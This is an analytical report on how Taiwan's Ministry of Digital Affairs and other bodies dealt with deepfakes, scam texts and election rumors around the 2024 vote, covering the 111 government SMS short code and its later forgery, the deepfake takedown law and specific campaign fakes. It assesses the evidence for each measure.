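# Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, deepfakes and information integrity in the 2024 election

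## The ministry, its powers and its methods before the campaign

On 13 January 2024 Taiwan elected a president and a new legislature. Three tickets ran for the presidency. Lai Ching-te, then vice-president, ran with Hsiao Bi-khim for the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which had governed since 2016 and opposes closer ties with China. Hou Yu-ih ran with Jaw Shaw-kong for the Kuomintang, which favors more dialogue with Beijing. Ko Wen-je ran with Cynthia Wu for the younger Taiwan People's Party. Lai won, but the DPP lost its majority in the legislature.

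The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as its own territory and was trying to sway Taiwanese opinion long before the 2024 election. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a history from the Taiwanese research group IORG, dates the government's organized response to 2017. FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference, which means deceptive or coordinated foreign influence on public debate and can use true statements as well as false ones. In November 2018, Taiwan held local elections and a set of referendums at the same time. Audrey Tang, then a cabinet minister without portfolio, later counted about a dozen openings for manipulators in that vote, since every referendum topic already divided people. After the presidential election of January 2020, rumors spread about the vote count. One claimed that the CIA had supplied invisible ink that moved votes from one candidate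 to another. Tang recounted it that month in a transcript on archive.tw, an archive of Tang's public conversations.

Tang, a programmer who entered politics through the protest movement that occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014, became the first head of the Ministry of Digital Affairs when it opened at the end of August 2022. The ministry writes its abbreviation in lower case, moda. Its first crisis came some weeks before the opening, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in early August and China responded with military drills. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with New York Times*, Tang said that the ministry's website went online in the same hour that missiles flew over the island. That day attackers flooded government sites with 23 times the previous daily peak of traffic, and ordinary visitors could not get in. A hostile message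 about Pelosi also appeared on signboards outside a railway station.

The signboards belonged to a commercial vendor, and nobody had broken into the government's network. But a rumor spread that somebody had, and journalists who went to the ministries' websites to check it found them slow or offline, so each attack made the other worse. In another transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang compared disinformation to a typhoon, which people can see coming days ahead, and cyberattacks to earthquakes, which give at most 10 or 20 seconds of warning. The first official document Tang signed as minister opened a public consultation on bringing signboards in places like railway stations under the government's cybersecurity rules.

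### Who held which power

The government formed moda from four groups of officials: the digital-government staff of the National Development Council, some of the telecommunications staff of the National Communications Commission (NCC), the economics ministry's platform-economy staff and the cabinet's cybersecurity department. A month before the ministry opened, the Taiwan FactCheck Center (2022), an independent fact-checking organization, published a radio interview in which Tang said the government was combining them because any joint project had needed the agreement of three agency heads and three ministers without portfolio.

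When asked about disinformation in the same interview, Tang first mentioned the NCC, the independent communications regulator. Tang said the NCC would keep its foot on the brake while moda pressed the accelerator. The NCC remained responsible for supervising the large international platforms.

By the spring of 2024 moda had authority over e-commerce vendors, online games and some third-party payment systems. It also administered the law on electronic signatures and took part in the government's anti-fraud work. Tang listed these powers in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, which archive.tw (2024) dates to 27 March, ten weeks after the vote. The list did not yet include online advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google, though Tang expected to gain authority over them within a couple of months. So moda had no power of its own over paid political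 messages on social media during the campaign.

Other bodies held the powers that mattered most in an election. The Central Election Commission (CEC) ran the vote and could impose fines under the election acts, which the legislature had amended in May 2023 to cover deepfakes. The police had run a unit for investigating disinformation since October 2018, and the military set up a rapid-response unit in 2019. In January 2024, the month of the vote, the Investigation Bureau of the Ministry of Justice formally opened a Cognitive Warfare Research Center. Prosecutors could go further than any of these bodies by bringing criminal charges. The Supreme Prosecutors Office (2023) set out the possible charges in a case study on AI-generated election falsehoods. One carries up to five years in prison for spreading falsehoods to help or hurt a candidate, if they could harm the public or another person.

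Moda's one technical arm in this field was the National Institute of Cyber Security, which came under the ministry in January 2023. The institute analyzes threats at the national level, and its research covers information manipulation and fraud. It advises other ministries and investigates for them, but other bodies decide whether to fine or prosecute.

A broader law might have changed this. In 2022 the government proposed a Digital Intermediary Services Act, modeled on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms. According to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*, the government withdrew it because of public concern about censorship. Taiwan lived under martial law from 1949 to 1987, and many voters remember state control of the press. They also had more recent reasons for suspicion. In 2019 and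 2020 police had brought more charges against individuals for spreading rumors, under a public-order law that Yu thinks defines "rumor" too loosely, and human rights groups had objected. An earlier attempt at a platform law, in 2018, also never reached deliberation in the legislature.

The government could still pass laws against fraud. Yu describes a fundamental shift of priority toward fraud from 2022, partly because scams had become the more urgent problem and partly because the state had reached the limit of what it could do directly about disinformation. A package of five laws in May 2023 included identity checks for online advertisers and made platforms liable in some cases. Tang's example was an investment scam that uses a celebrity's face. If a platform ignores a warning and leaves the advertisement up, it has to compensate the victims for their losses. Few people defend a scammer's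 right to speak, so the government could regulate impersonation in scams without ruling on anyone's political opinions. Fraud laws also suited moda, whose powers covered commerce and identity.

### Why moda started with the sender

Researchers often break an influence operation into four parts: actor, behavior, content and distribution. For example, a company and one employee (the actors) might run a thousand accounts (the behavior) that repeat a false story about a bank (the content), which then spreads through family chat groups (the distribution). A fact-checker works on the content, while an analyst who maps how the story spread works on the distribution.

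About two months before the vote, Tang told the New York Times that moda was moving to the first two parts and that its main work no longer lay in the others. The argument rested on cost. To deceive people in a particular community, a manipulator used to need someone who knew its language and habits. With generative AI, Tang said, one such expert can train a model that delivers perhaps 80 percent of the quality almost for free, in 10,000 conversations at once. Many of those conversations would be private messages, each worded for its reader, and tracing them one by one would be hopeless. (The figures are Tang's illustration and do not come from a measurement.)

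Tang told the Stanford students that most foreign operations now aimed to make Taiwanese people hate each other, often without saying anything false. Fact-checkers have nothing to correct in a post that is inflammatory but true. Tang also wanted to keep officials from judging speech. In a later conversation on archive.tw, Tang said that the government had always avoided a direct role in "disinformation oversight" and left that work to civic groups, such as the volunteer fact-checking project Cofacts.

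The ministry tried to make genuine senders easy to recognize. The government gained a reserved number, 111, for its text messages and a shared short web address at gov.tw. Tang hoped people would then start to assume that a message from an unknown sender came from a bot until the sender proved otherwise. The more ambitious part, a legally binding digital signature for everyone who pays to promote a post, was meant to stop one person from posing as ten thousand. It was still a plan in March 2024, when the amended signature law was before the legislature.

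Elliot Stewart, one of the Stanford students, pointed out a gap in the signature scheme. If a Chinese agency pays a Taiwanese influencer to read out a script, the signature identifies the influencer but not the agency. Tang replied that investigators would at least have a trail to follow under the Anti-Infiltration Act, the 2019 law against foreign interference in Taiwan's democratic processes. That is a fair answer for paid posts, but it does little about people who pass on a manipulative story because they believe it, since anyone posting under a real name passes every identity check. Yu considers this mixture of foreign influence and sincere domestic argument the most serious threat Taiwan faces.

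### Humor over rumor

Tang's best-known method, which Tang calls "humor over rumor," is older than the ministry. Officials answer a rumor quickly, with a joke that carries the correct fact. Tang brought the idea of an open, rapid and structured response to rumors before the cabinet in March 2017, as minister without portfolio, and the humorous version took hold in the following years. In January 2020, Tang said disinformation had never been a priority of Tang's office and had taken up only two intensive stretches of a month or two each.

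In May 2019 Tang described the working rules in an interview on archive.tw. Each ministry had a team that watched for false stories and had to publish an equally convincing answer within 60 minutes. The answer could be a short film, a picture card or a livestream by the minister. To save time, ministers approved answers to likely questions in advance, and senior officials kept a channel open around the clock for anything that escalated. The cabinet timed every ministry and displayed the results on something like a scoreboard, where ministries competed. That July, Premier Su Tseng-chang turned the practice into what Yu calls the 222 principle: a title of at most 20 characters, a text of at most 200 and two images, all within an hour.

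The hour was based on the habits of Taiwanese newsrooms. Television stations would pick up a rumor from social media with little checking, and their clips would then circulate on social media. Tang estimated that this cycle took about an hour. After six hours, every outlet had settled on its version of the story, and any correction looked weak.

Tang's example was a rumor during a March 2019 legislative by-election in Tainan that people were dumping pomelos, a large citrus fruit, into a reservoir. Tang called it a complete fabrication. The Council of Agriculture answered within the hour with a press release and a livestream in Taiwanese, the language of many older voters in the south. The case illustrates speed well, but it is harder to tell whether the response changed minds, because the scoreboard tracked how fast ministries answered and nobody seems to have asked people who had heard the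 rumor.

Outside the rapid-response teams, the government could be slow. Huang Chao-hui, the first chief editor of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, recalled in the 2022 radio interview that agencies sometimes left the center's questions unanswered for two months in its early days. Tang explained that officials had feared appearing to favor the center, which was persistently rumored to be Tang's own creation. The cabinet eventually addressed this by publishing more data for everyone at once. Huang agreed that replies had since become much faster.

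The most famous joke came at the start of the pandemic, in February 2020, when the Ministry of Health and Welfare introduced a Shiba Inu called Zongchai on its social media accounts. People were then arguing over masks; some insisted that only the highest medical grade worked, others that masks did harm. The dog put a paw to its mouth, and the caption told people to wear a mask as a reminder to keep unwashed hands off their faces. Tang told Verfürth, in *Taiwan is standing up to disinformation*, that this moved the conversation to hand-washing, on which everyone agreed, and that tap-water use rose afterwards. The explanation is plausible, but the rise in water use is weak evidence for it, since a new epidemic and daily official briefings gave people plenty of other reasons to wash their hands.

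Both examples come from other ministries and predate moda. Tang told Verfürth that humorous memes had "outcompeted rage-baiting" in the 2024 election, but did not name a meme or a ministry that had made one. As Tang describes the procedure, whoever spots a false story flags it to the ministry responsible for the subject, and that ministry drafts the reply. A rumor about farming goes to the agriculture ministry, and one about ballots goes to the CEC. Moda would answer rumors about digital services or cyberattacks, so it may have had few occasions to respond with humor.

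Tang's one personal contribution was to give up all rights to Tang's own face so that anyone could use it in a joke. The government's Hakka Affairs Council did so without asking.

### Prebunking and the deepfaked Tang

That open license made possible the best-known Taiwanese example of prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim or a trick before they meet it, whereas debunking corrects a claim after it has spread. In a conversation on archive.tw, Tang compares prebunking to a vaccine, which shows the immune system something that resembles the virus. People first learn that a technique exists. They then watch a harmless example, find out how somebody made it, and pick up a simple habit for the next time, so that they already know the trick when they meet a hostile version.

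In this case the technique was the deepfake, synthetic video or audio that convincingly depicts a person saying or doing something they never did. In a short video, a deepfake of Tang told viewers to verify before forwarding. Tang told the Stanford students that the message was also that anyone with a MacBook and 12 hours of computing could now make one.

Tang's accounts of who made the video vary. Tang told the students and Verfürth of having "deepfaked myself" in 2022. In the radio interview of July 2022, much closer to the event, Tang credited a young friend, who had swapped in Tang's face on a very ordinary computer in perhaps less than a day or two. In *My face and where they come from*, an undated column published by PDIS, Tang's office as minister without portfolio, Tang attributed the production to a body that the English version calls the Office of Science and Technology Association.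 These accounts are compatible if Tang lent the face and others did the work. The date of the radio interview shows that the video was made before moda opened, while Tang was still in the earlier post, though Tang later cited it as part of the preparation for the 2024 vote.

Tang said on the radio that in the days of lead type a printed page looked like proof, until people discovered that they could download the same typefaces and print a convincing old newspaper at home. Tang expected face-swapping to go the same way, with people who had tried it themselves no longer trusting a face on a screen. The advice to verify first also applies to more than face-swapping. Less than a month before the vote, the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing* reported that most false video and audio still relied on older methods, such as edited pictures or real footage in a false context, so someone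 who had learned to look out only for synthetic faces would have missed most of it.

Tang has said that deepfakes had little or no effect on the 2024 result and has linked that to the early warning. But the whole country could see the warning, so there is no unwarned group for comparison. A proper test would randomly choose who sees the video, show everyone the same fakes, and repeat the exercise weeks later to see whether the effect lasts. Tang cites no such test in these interviews. Serious researchers have studied the method. *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* (Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) draws on work at Cambridge University, the Google unit Jigsaw and the charity BBC Media Action, and describes trials in a range of settings that examine the method's limits as well as its benefits. The guide covers prebunking in general, so it doesn't show what the Taiwanese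 video achieved.

Ukraine offers a closer parallel. In March 2022 a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky called on Ukrainian troops to surrender. The Ukrainian government had warned days earlier that Russia might release such a video, and Zelensky promptly denied it. An expert quoted in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's report on the case thought that without the warning and the denial, even a crude fake could have done more damage. Meta also removed the video from its platforms. Because the warning was combined with a denial and a removal, the case can't show how much the warning did alone. The warning also didn't reach everyone. The video kept circulating on the Russian network VK, along with a new story that Zelensky really had recorded it and later blamed hackers.

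Tang uses the word "prebunking" more broadly than most researchers do. Tang includes replying within about an hour of a rumor's appearance, which researchers would normally call debunking, and even holding a day-long citizens' assembly on the subject. When Verfürth asked whether a claim that is already public can be prebunked, Tang said yes, if monitoring is good and the answer comes within 60 minutes, because the answer then reaches most people before the rumor does. This reasoning holds for people who haven't yet heard the rumor when they see the correction.

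The outcome depends on who hears what first, which is hard to observe in Taiwan. Much of the country's gossip travels through LINE, an encrypted messaging service whose private groups search engines cannot read. Tang acknowledged in 2019 that some rumors grew there without officials noticing. The 60 minutes start when a ministry learns of a rumor, which may have been circulating in family groups for days by then.

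## The 111 short code for government text messages

Moda's most visible attempt to make genuine senders recognizable was the 111 short code for government text messages. By 2023, scammers were texting people in the government's name, demanding payments or threatening to freeze their assets. Imitation was easy because most agencies texted from ordinary ten-digit numbers. Only a few had a memorable short code, such as 1922, the epidemic hotline. On 25 August 2023, Tang announced that all agencies would be able to text from 111. The ministry presented this as protection against scams and did not mention the coming election in its announcement.

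### From the agency to the phone

To remind a customer about an unpaid bill, the state-owned Taiwan Water Corporation would need authorization from the Ministry of Digital Affairs and an account on the 111 platform. Its staff could then type the message into a web page, upload a file with thousands of messages, or connect the billing system to send reminders automatically. The platform accepts connections only from approved internet addresses and encrypts the data. Under the ministry's current rules for the platform, *政府 111專屬短碼簡訊平臺管理及使用說明*, staff who send messages by hand must first check the text for errors and make sure it is going to the right people.

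The platform hands the message to a telecom company, and the scheme's security depends mostly on this step. Moda arranged for the telecom companies to check texts at the sending end and allow the number 111 only on messages from the platform, whether the sender was in Taiwan or abroad. The customer's phone shows 111 as the sender. The text now opens with the last three digits of the customer's phone number, followed by the agency's name. Recipients cannot reply to a 111 message, and agencies may not ask them to send anything back.

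In early 2024 the ministry said only that agencies would give priority to links under gov.tw, the government's web domain. The current rules allow only links to government domains. Agencies can make short gov.tw links with a service that the ministry launched in 2022. By the end of 2025 they had created more than 45,000 of these links, and people had used them over 110 million times, according to the ministry's April 2026 report to the legislature.

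### A slow start

The trial began in late September 2023. President Tsai Ing-wen and the heads of the telecom companies joined Tang for the public launch on 24 October, where Tang put the cost of the first phase at NT$12 million, roughly US$370,000. FTV News' *Government launches '111' text messaging platform* (2023) reported that six agencies had joined and that the whole central government was expected to follow by January. Early participants included the health, justice, economic and labor ministries, the research institute Academia Sinica and the Tainan city government, according to the National Immigration Agency.

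By early November the platform had sent 80,111 messages, the ministry told the Taipei Times. That was about one for every 290 of Taiwan's roughly 23.4 million people. On 4 January 2024, nine days before the vote, a joint procurement contract opened the service to agencies and state-owned companies across the country. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The 111 Government SMS Platform Sent Out Over 4 Million Messages* reported 4.32 million messages from 24 agencies by the end of January.

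Even if each of those messages had gone to a different person, more than four out of five residents would not have received one by then, over two weeks after the election. Most of the messages were also routine, so a typical voter in January 2024 had at most received something like a bill from 111. The ministry's examples are water and electricity bills, overdue taxes, fines, pension notices and changes to hospital appointments.

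The ministry expected to reach 100 million messages by the end of 2024, but by mid-2025 just over 60 million had been sent, by more than 500 agencies and state-owned companies. The total passed 100 million by the end of December 2025, a year late, with more than 600 agencies taking part. That is a little over four messages per resident in more than two years. Roughly 40 million of those messages went out in the second half of 2025, so the platform was growing faster by then.

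### What the code could do for an election

Tang thought the code would also help against political manipulation. In the New York Times interview published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang argued that once people knew that public bodies sent texts from 111, they could treat a message from any other number claiming to come from a ministry or a city government as a scam. Tang said this would make it much harder for impostors to "take over the narratives."

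If someone texted thousands of voters in the name of the Central Election Commission to say that their polling station had moved, voters could tell the message was fake because it didn't come from 111, without waiting for a fact-checker to find it. This would work only if the commission always used 111 and voters knew it. The commission does not appear on the published lists of early users, but those lists are incomplete.

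In January 2024 Tang's rule didn't hold for the government as a whole. FTV's Chinese report on the launch told viewers that official texts from any other number would in future be scams, but only 24 agencies had used the platform by the end of January, compared with more than 600 two years later. Agencies that had not joined still had to text from other numbers, so a voter who applied the rule strictly could have deleted a genuine notice about a fine or a medical appointment. People who keep receiving real government messages from other numbers also learn to ignore the number, which is the habit the code was supposed to break.

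The rule worked better for individual agencies. Taiwan Water and the electricity company Taipower moved all their texts to 111 in January 2024, so a water bill texted from any other number was fake. But a police notice from June 2024 described a customer who received a text from someone posing as Taiwan Water, demanding NT$395 and threatening to cut off the supply. The customer followed the link, entered credit card details and lost NT$60,000. A reserved number protects only people who notice when it is missing, and a threat to cut off the water distracts them from checking the number.

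The code also doesn't show whether a message is true. Rosalind, a Cofacts volunteer, marked one reported text as containing true information, citing only that it had come through the 111 platform. That is good evidence of who sent it, and for a bill it may be all anyone needs to know. But a genuine agency can still make a mistake, as a mistranslated government alert showed in the week of the vote. The platform's rules make agencies responsible for accuracy and forbid them to rely on a text message as the only verification for a payment or transfer.

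Most election rumors are not presented as government texts. When an uncle forwards a false story about vote-counting on LINE, or a stranger tells one on TikTok or YouTube, neither claims that the government wrote it, so checking for the 111 number would not expose it. The sender number is also lost when someone copies a 111 message into a family chat, and a screenshot of one is no harder to fake than any other picture. Tang's argument therefore applies only to impersonation of the government by text message, which is a small part of what voters faced.

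### "Cannot be impersonated"

At the launch, Tang promised that scammers at home or abroad could not impersonate 111, and the August announcement and the New York Times interview contain similar assurances. Tang explained that the government had reserved all three- and four-digit codes beginning with 1, and that texts from abroad arrive with a much longer number. Given these safeguards and the telecom companies' checks, the promise sounded reasonable.

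In November 2024, people reported scam texts that seemed to come from 111 but linked to non-government websites. According to a Central News Agency report quoted on Cofacts, the ministry said that nobody had hacked the platform and that telecom companies blocked forged 111 messages. It said it would investigate whether someone had found another technique. The link convention appears to have helped, since the unfamiliar addresses made recipients suspicious.

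The Taipei Times (2025) reported the following May, citing DPP legislator Tsai Chi-chang, that police had broken up a ring in southern Taiwan that was sending fake 111 messages. Soon afterwards the ministry acknowledged that fraud groups were sending texts as 111 through illegal equipment that used 2G, an old mobile standard. These messages bypassed the telecom companies' systems, so the checks there could not stop them. Tang's promise was accurate only for the official network, because phones could still receive forged 111 messages from outside it. However, the known cases began ten months after the election, and there is no sign that anyone forged the number during the campaign.

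The ministry responded by adding the last three digits of the recipient's phone number to each text and moving the agency's name to the start. Its announcement, *111 Government-Exclusive Shortcode Messages Further Upgraded to Include the Last Three Digits*, dates the change to June without giving a year. The year must be 2025, because the announcement was a response to the forgeries and its total of 60 million messages falls between the totals for January 2024 and December 2025.

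The digits help because a forger who transmits to every phone in an area does not know the owners' numbers. But anyone who texts a particular number knows its last digits, so people have to check the digits together with the sender number. The ministry now teaches a three-step routine of checking the sender number, digits and agency name, which is safer than the original advice but harder to remember. Messages already carried the agency's name in early 2024, so the digits were the only new information.

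Phones also needed changing, which was the responsibility of the National Communications Commission. Its acting chairman, Chen Chung-shu, told legislators that since September 2023 the commission had required manufacturers to set phones for Taiwanese users to refuse 2G messages. Tang had first given the assurance in August, before this requirement, but when Tang repeated it at the October launch, the commission was already trying to block 2G messages. The change was slow to take effect. Chen said the setting would apply to new Android models approved from May 2025, and that iPhones would get it through updates by the end of that year. Some older phones could not be updated at all.

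### Damaged networks and bank codes

Another reason Tang chose text messages is that they need very little bandwidth, so they may still get through when an earthquake or an attack has damaged the telephone network. In early 2023, ships cut both undersea cables between Taiwan and the Matsu islands within a week. Tang told the New York Times that the ministry was preparing for a combined attack in which people receive a manipulative message and the internet then goes down before they can check it. An official text could still reach people during such an outage.

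That is a sensible use for the code, but it works only if the agency can reach the platform and the recipient has a mobile signal. Moda was therefore also developing satellite links and "disaster roaming," which lets customers of all three large telecom companies use whichever network survives in their area. In such an emergency, 111 would be more useful than its record of bills suggests, provided people had already learned the number.

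Among banks, only state-run ones could use 111, and in March 2024 legislators asked what private banks could do about scammers who impersonated them. The Taipei Times reported that the communications commission and the telecom companies had reached a preliminary agreement on five-digit codes, each made up of 68 followed by the bank's existing three-digit code. Taipei Fubon Bank, whose bank code is 012, would text from 68012. Banks could decide whether to join, and a trial could start in April.

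Giving each bank its own code closes a gap, since a scammer who can no longer pose convincingly as the tax office may pose as a bank instead. It also gives people more to learn. 111 was appealing because one number covered the whole government. A customer of two private banks would have to learn two more numbers, and find out whether each bank had joined, before they could judge a text from an unfamiliar number.

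### Did fraud fall?

The ministry has offered little evidence that the code reduced fraud. In early 2024 it pointed to people who had received a 111 text from the justice ministry's enforcement agency, learned that they owed money and paid. It took this as proof that citizens recognized and trusted government messages. But people also pay fake water bills sent by text. The example would be stronger evidence if the ministry had asked those people whether they had looked at the number, and what they would have done if the same text had come from a different number.

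In November 2023 the ministry also credited its policies, including 111, with reducing scams, but the figures it gave did not measure texts that impersonate the government. For example, reports of fraud on online gaming platforms had fallen from 1,600 in March to about 200 in October, and most of that period came before the 111 trial. Police also reported fewer leaks of personal data from online shops, where a separate measure was replacing customers' names and phone numbers on parcels with codes.

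Legislators complained that the short-code platform was the only memorable thing moda had done about fraud, according to a ministry report of April 2024, and demanded quarterly evidence of results. They cited a 21 percent rise in fraud cases over the first five months of a year. Given the report's date, that year must have been 2023 or earlier, before the platform existed, so the rise isn't evidence that the platform failed.

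No independent study seems to have measured how many people know the 111 rule or whether they fall for fewer fake texts because of it. Because the rollout was gradual, researchers could have tested its effect fairly by comparing the change in losses from fake water and electricity bills after January 2024 with the change in losses from texts impersonating agencies that joined later. They could also have surveyed people by showing them real and forged messages and asking which they believed.

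Impersonation has continued. The National Immigration Agency's *Frequent scam text messages* relays a warning from Taipei's motor vehicle office that fake government texts are increasing, along with advice to look for 111. In August 2026 moda's cybersecurity agency told the Central News Agency that fraud groups were again using the government's name in texts and phone calls. It advised people to check what the sender is asking for, because the agency never texts people asking them to download software and never asks for passwords or bank transfers.

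## Deepfakes and false claims in the campaign and the count

The 111 code could show who had sent a text message, but it could not help a candidate whose voice someone had forged. For forgeries, the legislature had added a takedown procedure to the Presidential and Vice Presidential Election and Recall Act, in amendments dated 9 June 2023. Moda did not run the procedure; the police examined suspect recordings, the Interior Ministry wrote the detailed rules, and candidates sent their own requests to the platforms.

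### A two-day deadline for platforms

Under Article 47-3 of the act, candidates who learn that a deepfake of themselves is on television, radio or the internet can fill in a form, pay a fee and ask the police to examine it. If the police find that it is a deepfake, the candidate sends the finding and a written request to the broadcaster or platform, with a copy to the election commission. Within two days, a broadcaster must stop showing the item and a platform must restrict access to it or remove it. For six months, or longer if the case goes to court, both must keep the item, the usage records and the details of anyone who paid to publish it.

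The act defines a deepfake as a false depiction of a person's words or actions, made by computer synthesis or other technology, that is convincing enough for others to believe it. The definition does not mention AI, so it could arguably also cover a skillful edit made without it. Fact-checkers usually define the term more narrowly. The Taiwan FactCheck Center, for example, uses "deepfake" only for the products of machine learning and calls conventional fakes, such as an edited photograph or an old clip with a new caption, "cheapfakes".

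A platform that fails to act on a valid request faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (roughly US$6,400 to US$320,000) under Article 96, and further fines if it still fails to act. Under Article 90, anyone who spreads a deepfake of a candidate to sway the result, in a way that could harm the public or another person, can go to prison for up to seven years, two more than for other election falsehoods. A court can increase the sentence by half if the person acted for profit.

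Only candidates, prospective candidates and people involved in a recall vote can use the procedure, and only for their own voice or image. It is available from the official announcement of the election, which the commission issued in September 2023, until the day before polling. Even within that period it could be too slow, because a platform that received a request on Friday 12 January would have had until Sunday, the day after the vote, to act. The article also sets no deadline for the police.

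The same amendments tightened the rules on campaign advertising. Media companies and platforms had to name whoever paid for an advertisement, refuse buyers from abroad or from China, Hong Kong or Macau, and keep records for four years. These rules resembled Tang's idea of checking the sender instead of the content, but the election commission wrote them.

### The fakes of the campaign

On the evening of 16 August 2023, several newsrooms received an email with a 58-second recording, supposedly from an internal meeting of the Taiwan People's Party. A voice like Ko Wen-je's mocked Lai Ching-te's visit to the United States and said that people who turned out to support him could collect 800 dollars each. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023) describes the recording's sentences as jumbled and incomplete. Ko's party immediately called the recording a fake and reported it to the authorities.

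Checking the recording was harder. Hung, Fu and colleagues report in *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election* that a fact-checking organization consulted experts, who could not say for certain whether it was forged. It took nine days, until 25 August, for the Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau to announce that detection software had found it very likely to be a deepfake. Ko could not have used the new procedure, because the election announcement was still weeks away. It is unclear how many people heard the recording, but at least one newsroom that received it, the broadcaster TVBS, held it back until it could verify the file.

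In November, while the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party were negotiating a joint ticket, an obscure YouTube account posted a video in which Lai appeared to praise the idea. The Taiwan FactCheck Center compared it with news footage of his remarks on 16 November, when he said that the two parties did not represent mainstream opinion in Taiwan. Somebody had cut out the "not." Lai's lips in the video did not match the sound, and experts thought that AI had produced or altered the voice. The new procedure suited this fake well, because it showed a candidate, it appeared within the legal period, and the act's broad definition could cover its mixture of cutting and synthesis. But the center's account does not mention an application to the police, and the original footage was enough to expose the fake.

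Other fakes showed people who were not candidates. In December a fake TikTok video showed Xi Jinping telling the Taiwanese to cherish their right to vote. It seems to have begun as satire, since one of the first accounts to post it made fun of Xi regularly. But other users added captions saying he supported the opposition candidates. The center traced the pictures to a 2018 meeting at which Xi had not mentioned Taiwan.

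Later that month, a clip circulated that appeared to show the US congressman Rob Wittman endorsing Lai and his running mate. Li (2024), in the Taiwan FactCheck Center analysis *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, says that it most likely started with a private TikTok account and then spread to Reddit, Facebook and the Taiwanese forum PTT. The center found the original footage, a 2022 interview about Ukraine for a Washington television station that somebody had dubbed with a synthetic voice. Most Taiwanese voters did not know Wittman's voice, so the fake was harder for them to spot than one of Lai. Nobody could use Article 47-3 against the clip because Wittman was not a candidate in Taiwan.

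Lai could have used it against a recording from the last month of the campaign in which a voice like his said that he was "immoral Lai" and that his party was full of scandals. The center sent the recording to forensic experts, who concluded that the voice was synthetic. But by then many of the AI videos in circulation used invented presenters rather than imitating politicians. In one, a female host repeated a decade-old rumor that Lai had children with mistresses. The center found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on the video, and 98 had published their first posts between September and December 2022.

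The largest group of presenter videos drew on "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen," a 318-page document full of false allegations about the outgoing president. The Strategist's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, traced how the document spread. Someone uploaded it to Zenodo, an open repository for research data, and from 2 January a network of accounts promoted it on X, Facebook, Reddit and TikTok. Between 4 and 10 January, linked YouTube channels posted at least 490 videos about it, some with AI-generated presenters reading from the text. YouTube then suspended the channels. The institute thought the network was probably Spamouflage, a large group of fake accounts with links to Chinese law enforcement. Its evidence included the network's posting patterns and, in the document file, traces of a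 Chinese word processor that few people use outside mainland China.

The 490 videos are evidence of the operators' effort, but they don't show how many voters watched. The institute judged that the Chinese operations it found probably had minimal effect on the election, though it said their effectiveness was difficult to assess. The takedown procedure did not cover the videos, because Tsai was not running for office and the presenters were not real people. It also did not cover a forged DNA test that supposedly proved Lai had an illegitimate child, because the test was a document and not a recording of Lai. Fake accounts mentioned the supposed child more than 13,000 times on 12 January, the day before the vote.

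The procedure therefore suited the kind of fake that legislators had feared, a convincing recording of a candidate, but much of what appeared in the final weeks was narrated by synthetic figures who were not impersonating a candidate. Such narration is also easy to produce. In a test, the center used ordinary online software to make a good-quality AI film in less than half an hour.

### When the tools disagree

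Even if a fake met every legal condition, the police laboratory still had to identify it as a fake. Some months before the vote, a video circulated of a man who looked like the vice premier, Cheng Wen-tsan, entering a hotel room with a woman. Cheng denied being the man. The Criminal Investigation Bureau ran the video through two commercial detection programs. Deepware detected no sign of a deepfake, perhaps because the picture was so poor, while Sensity estimated a 65 percent likelihood of one. The bureau called the result inconclusive.

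Weber Lai, a professor of radio and television, expressed surprise in the Taipei Times' *Deepfakes pose risk for the election* that equipment reportedly costing NT$20 million could not settle the case. But a detection program gives only a score, and a blurred, compressed video contains little for it to measure. Whether the 65 percent score means the video was probably fake depends on how often the program gives such a score to genuine videos of the same quality.

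Under Article 47-3, a candidate with an inconclusive result would have lacked the finding needed to make a platform act. An inconclusive result also doesn't help someone wronged by a fake, and it lets someone caught on a genuine recording keep denying it. Two DPP legislators, Lo Chih-cheng and Hung Sun-han, faced a similar problem during the campaign, when sexual videos that supposedly showed them circulated. Both said the footage was AI-generated. Hung and colleagues note that the video linked to Lo first appeared on a foreign pornographic website, which made it hard for his campaign to refute the story or get the video removed.

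### A false alarm from a genuine sender

The most disruptive false statement of the final week came from the defense ministry, which sent an emergency alert about a Chinese rocket launch to phones across the country at 3:17 p.m. on Tuesday 9 January. The Chinese text correctly said that a satellite had passed over, but the English text read "Missile flyover Taiwan airspace, be aware." The satellite had crossed southern Taiwan at an altitude of about 500 kilometers. The ministry later apologized for the translation.

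Taiwan AI Labs, a research organization with government backing, held a press conference the next day. Focus Taiwan's *'Troll groups' use missile alert debacle to influence election* (2024) reported that the lab had found clusters of suspiciously synchronized accounts spreading some 900 articles about the alert to particular online groups and amplifying the charge that the DPP was using the alert to interfere in the election. According to the Taipei Times, the lab had also detected a surge in AI-generated videos about supposed political scandals, but dated it to the week from 30 December to 6 January, before the alert.

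The lab did not explain what the 900 articles were or whether they were authentic, so they cannot all be assumed to be disinformation. Many critics were real, including the Kuomintang, which attacked the alert as an incident that the DPP had concocted for the election (Hioe, 2024). Coordinated accounts could simply pass such attacks on. Having a second person check the English text might have prevented the controversy.

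### Who did the checking

Volunteers and independent organizations did most of the daily fact-checking. Someone who received a doubtful message on LINE could forward it to a chatbot run by the Taiwan FactCheck Center, MyGoPen or Cofacts. Charles Yeh had started MyGoPen because online rumors confused his relatives. Cofacts relied on volunteers, and by 2024 it also used generative AI to offer a first clarification as soon as someone flagged a message. The Taiwan FactCheck Center published longer investigations by its own staff. For this election, it opened a dedicated section on its website (Chou, 2023, *2024 Presidential Election*) and drew up a list of experts to call about suspected AI fakes. To protect its independence, it takes no government money.

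Newsrooms differed in how carefully they checked disputed material. The Central News Agency, which receives public funds, waited for fact-checkers before judging a disputed recording. TVBS published a fabricated opinion poll on its website without checking it carefully, although the company's own polling center quickly warned managers that it was fake.

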